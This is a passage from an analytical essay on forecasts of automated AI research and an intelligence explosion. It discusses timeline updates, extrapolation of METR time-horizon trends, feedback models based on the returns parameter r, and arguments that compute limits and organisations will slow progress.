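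The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when participants assumed a threefold acceleration. The exact medians mean little because there were so few participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude. The survey also predates the acceleration at Anthropic, so participants might answer differently now.

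### How the dates moved during 2026

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. At that rate, the transition from full coding automation to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later revised the figure to 75% with data up to July. According to METR's list of research notes, Kwa also published a model in February with only eight parameters that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

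In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Eli Lifland's had shifted similarly. The group's model estimated the date of this milestone from METR's time horizons, which METR had revised in January to show faster growth.

By August, the group had grown unhappy with that method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they subtract 1 and estimate how fast the remainder doubles. If uplift rises from 1.5 to 2 in six months, the remainder has doubled from 0.5 to 1,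 and another six months at the same rate would bring uplift to 3. The new method changed their forecast dates only slightly. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

METR's assessment in November caused the largest change. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, which put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance. They then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways:

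| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
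| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates are close together, but they aren't independent evidence. Most of the methods use METR's estimate, data from Anthropic, or both, so an error in either source would shift several dates at once. If Tadepalli is right that research compute explains part of the acceleration, all the dates should be later.

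The February date deserves the least weight. METR's estimate had less than a 4% chance under the model, so either something unusual happened, the estimate is inaccurate or the model is wrong. Keeping only the runs that match the estimate assumes the first explanation. The date also depends on what else the runs must match. It moved later when Lifland and colleagues added the requirement of a 1.2 speedup in May 2026. They are trying to work out where the model went wrong and have reached no firm conclusion.

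### Extending the time horizon trend

Trend extrapolation needs no theory of how AI improves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach a time horizon of up to 27 hours and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If this continues for another year, the horizon will be

$$27\times 2^{12/3.6}\approx 270\text{ hours}$$

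which is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. It would pass 170 hours, about a month of work, around September 2027.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's original estimate, based on models from 2019 to 2025, was seven months, which would give only 89 hours after a year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated that the doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025. A later post, *METR Time Horizons*, reported that horizons were growing tenfold a year but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute and companies could no longer scale it up as quickly. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase per year, so the slowdown has not yet appeared.

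People can also react too strongly to a single new model. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from five for its predecessor, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the guess had been too low. By May, according to Clark, Cotra considered 100 hours by the end of the year a reasonable expectation. The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the original guess, but the comparison is loose because METR used new and harder tasks.

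The horizons are less certain than their growth. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend under different assumptions about human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The forecast of 270 hours could then be anywhere from about 120 to 620 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

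Even an accurate forecast of 270 hours would leave out much of what matters for automating research. A time horizon is measured at a 50% success rate. If a project has ten steps that each succeed half the time, and nobody notices or repeats a failed step, the whole project succeeds about once in a thousand tries. The 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks with checkable answers, and it doesn't measure how much agents speed up research, which depends on what people do while the agents work.

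METR (2026) tried to estimate that speedup with a game in which three researchers planned their work as if they had agents with a horizon of about 200 hours, 17 times that of the best models in February. They judged that they would get about three times as much done as with the February models, which implies

$$\text{speedup}\;\propto\;(\text{time horizon})^{0.39}$$

On this estimate, a tenfold longer horizon makes researchers about 2.5 times as productive. The players spent most of their time understanding results or checking the agents' work, and struggled to give the agents enough to do overnight. The estimate is a rough guess because it comes from three people imagining their own jobs, but it fits the evidence that human review becomes the bottleneck as agents improve.

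### Feedback models and the value of r

A trend line extends the recent pattern into the future, but each better model may speed up work on the next one. Feedback models include this effect. Their central quantity, usually called $r$, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the capability a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power.

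Suppose AI has fully automated research and the number of chips stays the same. To double software efficiency once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. The effort needed for each successive doubling also grows by this factor, because the easier improvements come first. But after each doubling, the same chips can do twice as much research per day. Each doubling therefore takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{\,1/r-1}$$

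times as long as the one before. If $r$ is greater than 1, the gains come faster and faster, and if it is less than 1, they slow down. The difference adds up quickly, as the following figures show for a first doubling that takes six months.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |
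| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. With $r=0.8$, fully automated research would still slow down, so full automation alone doesn't guarantee the explosion that Good predicted. Cunningham and colleagues make this point explicitly.

Unfortunately, current estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. They assume that both have tripled each year, which gives

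$$r\approx\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3}=1$$

They also list other estimates of the growth in efficiency, which imply very different values of $r$ if research effort triples each year. Growth of 1.5-fold a year, measured on small models, implies an $r$ of 0.37, and growth of 2.5-fold on frontier models implies 0.83. Those two estimates cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Estimates for the whole training process are 3.5-fold and tenfold, which imply 1.14 and 2.1.

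Research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, companies have needed more effort to make the same progress, and $r$ is lower.

### How strong the loop is now

The calculation with $r$ describes a future in which AI does all the research. For the present, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

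$$r\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how strongly better algorithms raise a model's capabilities, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how strongly those capabilities raise research productivity. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is about 6.5. If $r$ is 1, the loop sustains itself when each additional point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive, since $1/6.5\approx 0.15$.

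Based on reports from engineers at AI companies, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6, well short of 1. Doubling software efficiency currently raises research effort by a factor of about 1.5, but it would have to raise it by a factor of 2 for the next doubling to take no longer. Without new staff or chips, each doubling would therefore take about a third longer than the last.

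This doesn't contradict METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Anthropic keeps adding people and chips, and AI can speed up research without sustaining the acceleration by itself. Cunningham and colleagues also see evidence that the 9% has been rising, and Lifland and colleagues base their extrapolation of uplift per index point on the same observation. In a note published by METR in July (METR, 2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

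Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. It may not compound, however, because by Cotra's own account labor uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the current pace.

The main reason the loop might weaken is that AI researchers need chips for experiments. The formula for full automation leaves this out and assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Suppose labor counts for 55% of research effort and experiments for 45%, as in the model Tadepalli uses, and the amount of experimentation stays fixed. Doubling AI labor then multiplies research effort by only $2^{0.55}$, or 1.46. Even with $r=1.2$, each doubling of software efficiency would take 1.22 times as long as the last, so a loop that would speed up under the full-automation formula would slow down instead.

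However, better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs to train a model of a given quality. If that requirement fell as fast as software improved, the original formula would hold again. That depends partly on whether researchers can keep learning from small models or must test their ideas at full scale. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined how easily companies can replace experiments with labor, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

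AI may also speed up only some kinds of improvement. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, whereas improvements to training methods might not have a limit that close. If agents mainly improve kernels and other code whose performance is easy to measure, progress could surge and then stall when those gains run out, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

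More agents don't remove every limit on AI research, because some experiments can't start until others finish. This would hold even if AI companies' effective workforces grew from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two, as *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in early 2026. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July report in which Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that such limits could delay an explosion even after AI has automated research.

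### The case for slower change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on people and organizations than on capabilities.

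METR's own tests support the first part of this argument. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and all six fell short of the standard it sets for employees, including two that lead its capabilities index. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer at once, which isn't possible for a new research direction.

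The gap may not last, since Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better political science studies than those a leading researcher has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. They also cite an analysis finding that models' ability to choose experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of a human expert. These results are largely compatible, because choosing the next experiment is easier than choosing what to study.

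Clark and Anthropic both reply that AI can advance without radical new ideas. Progress would still require more modest new methods, and the models in Epoch's experiment failed to invent one as good as a recent human technique. For full automation to arrive in 2027, models would have to become good at inventing such methods within about a year.

The argument about organizations is strong for the economy as a whole but weaker for AI research. Hospitals and governments may take years to change how they work, but most frontier AI research happens at a few companies whose staff already use agents all day. Cunningham and colleagues show how AI research could accelerate while the rest of the economy changes slowly, if AI gets better at optimizing algorithms but not at most other work. Kapoor and colleagues could then be right about AI's effects even if SAR arrived in 2027. TED-AI is harder to reconcile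 with their view, because it requires AI to be better at open-ended tasks too.

Chips and energy could slow progress regardless of how good the agents are. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and power supplies, capital or the size of the economy may eventually prevent this. Suppose software efficiency triples each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, so that effective compute grows 13.5-fold. If training compute stopped growing, software would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to maintain the same overall pace:

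$$\frac{\ln 3+\ln 4.5}{\ln 3}\approx 2.4$$

A large gain from AI researchers could therefore just offset the slowdown in hardware growth. Lifland and Kokotajlo already expected slower growth in both training compute and staff when they graded their scenario.

The usual reply is that better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their model and cite revenue growth of about threefold a year. The economic loop is slower than the software loop because factories and power plants take years to build. AI companies also fund expansion mostly with investors' money rather than revenue, so expansion depends as much on investors' expectations as on results. A software loop could accelerate without new hardware if $r$ were well above 1, but current estimates don't establish that it is.

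### What forecasters could learn from small loops

Clark relies on small loops more than the other forecasters do. Clark's evidence includes Anthropic's training-speed test, the agents that worked on weak supervision, and PostTrainBench, in which agents fine-tune small open models. As of April 2026, the best agents scored 25–28% on that benchmark, compared with 51% for versions that the models' own developers had tuned. Clark expects such scores to rise quickly because scores on similar benchmarks did. These results measure how well AI performs particular steps, but not whether one round of improvement makes the next one easier.

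The AI Futures Project mostly uses evidence from whole companies, such as uplift, revenue and benchmark trends. This evidence reflects the combined effect of thousands of changes, but it doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of new staff and chips. Researchers studying a single agent that modifies its own tools can hold staff and chips fixed.

A training contest like the nanoGPT speedrun could provide an estimate of $r$. Suppose agents need 100 experiments to halve the number of training steps and another 200 to halve it again. Between the first halving and the second, cumulative effort triples, which is 1.58 doublings, while efficiency doubles once, so $r$ is about 0.63. The estimate would apply only to that contest. A fixed task runs out of possible improvements sooner than AI research as a whole, which biases the estimate downward, while agents' use of published human ideas biases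 it upward.

Repeating the contest with successive models would help estimate $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, which Cunningham and colleagues consider the hardest quantity in their condition to measure. If a model scoring five points higher on the capabilities index needs half as many experiments to reach the same result, each point has made research on that task about 15% more productive. Prime Intellect's comparison of 18 models in the speedrun comes close to such a test, but forecasters would need to know how much compute each model used to reach the same target and have results from more than one run per model.
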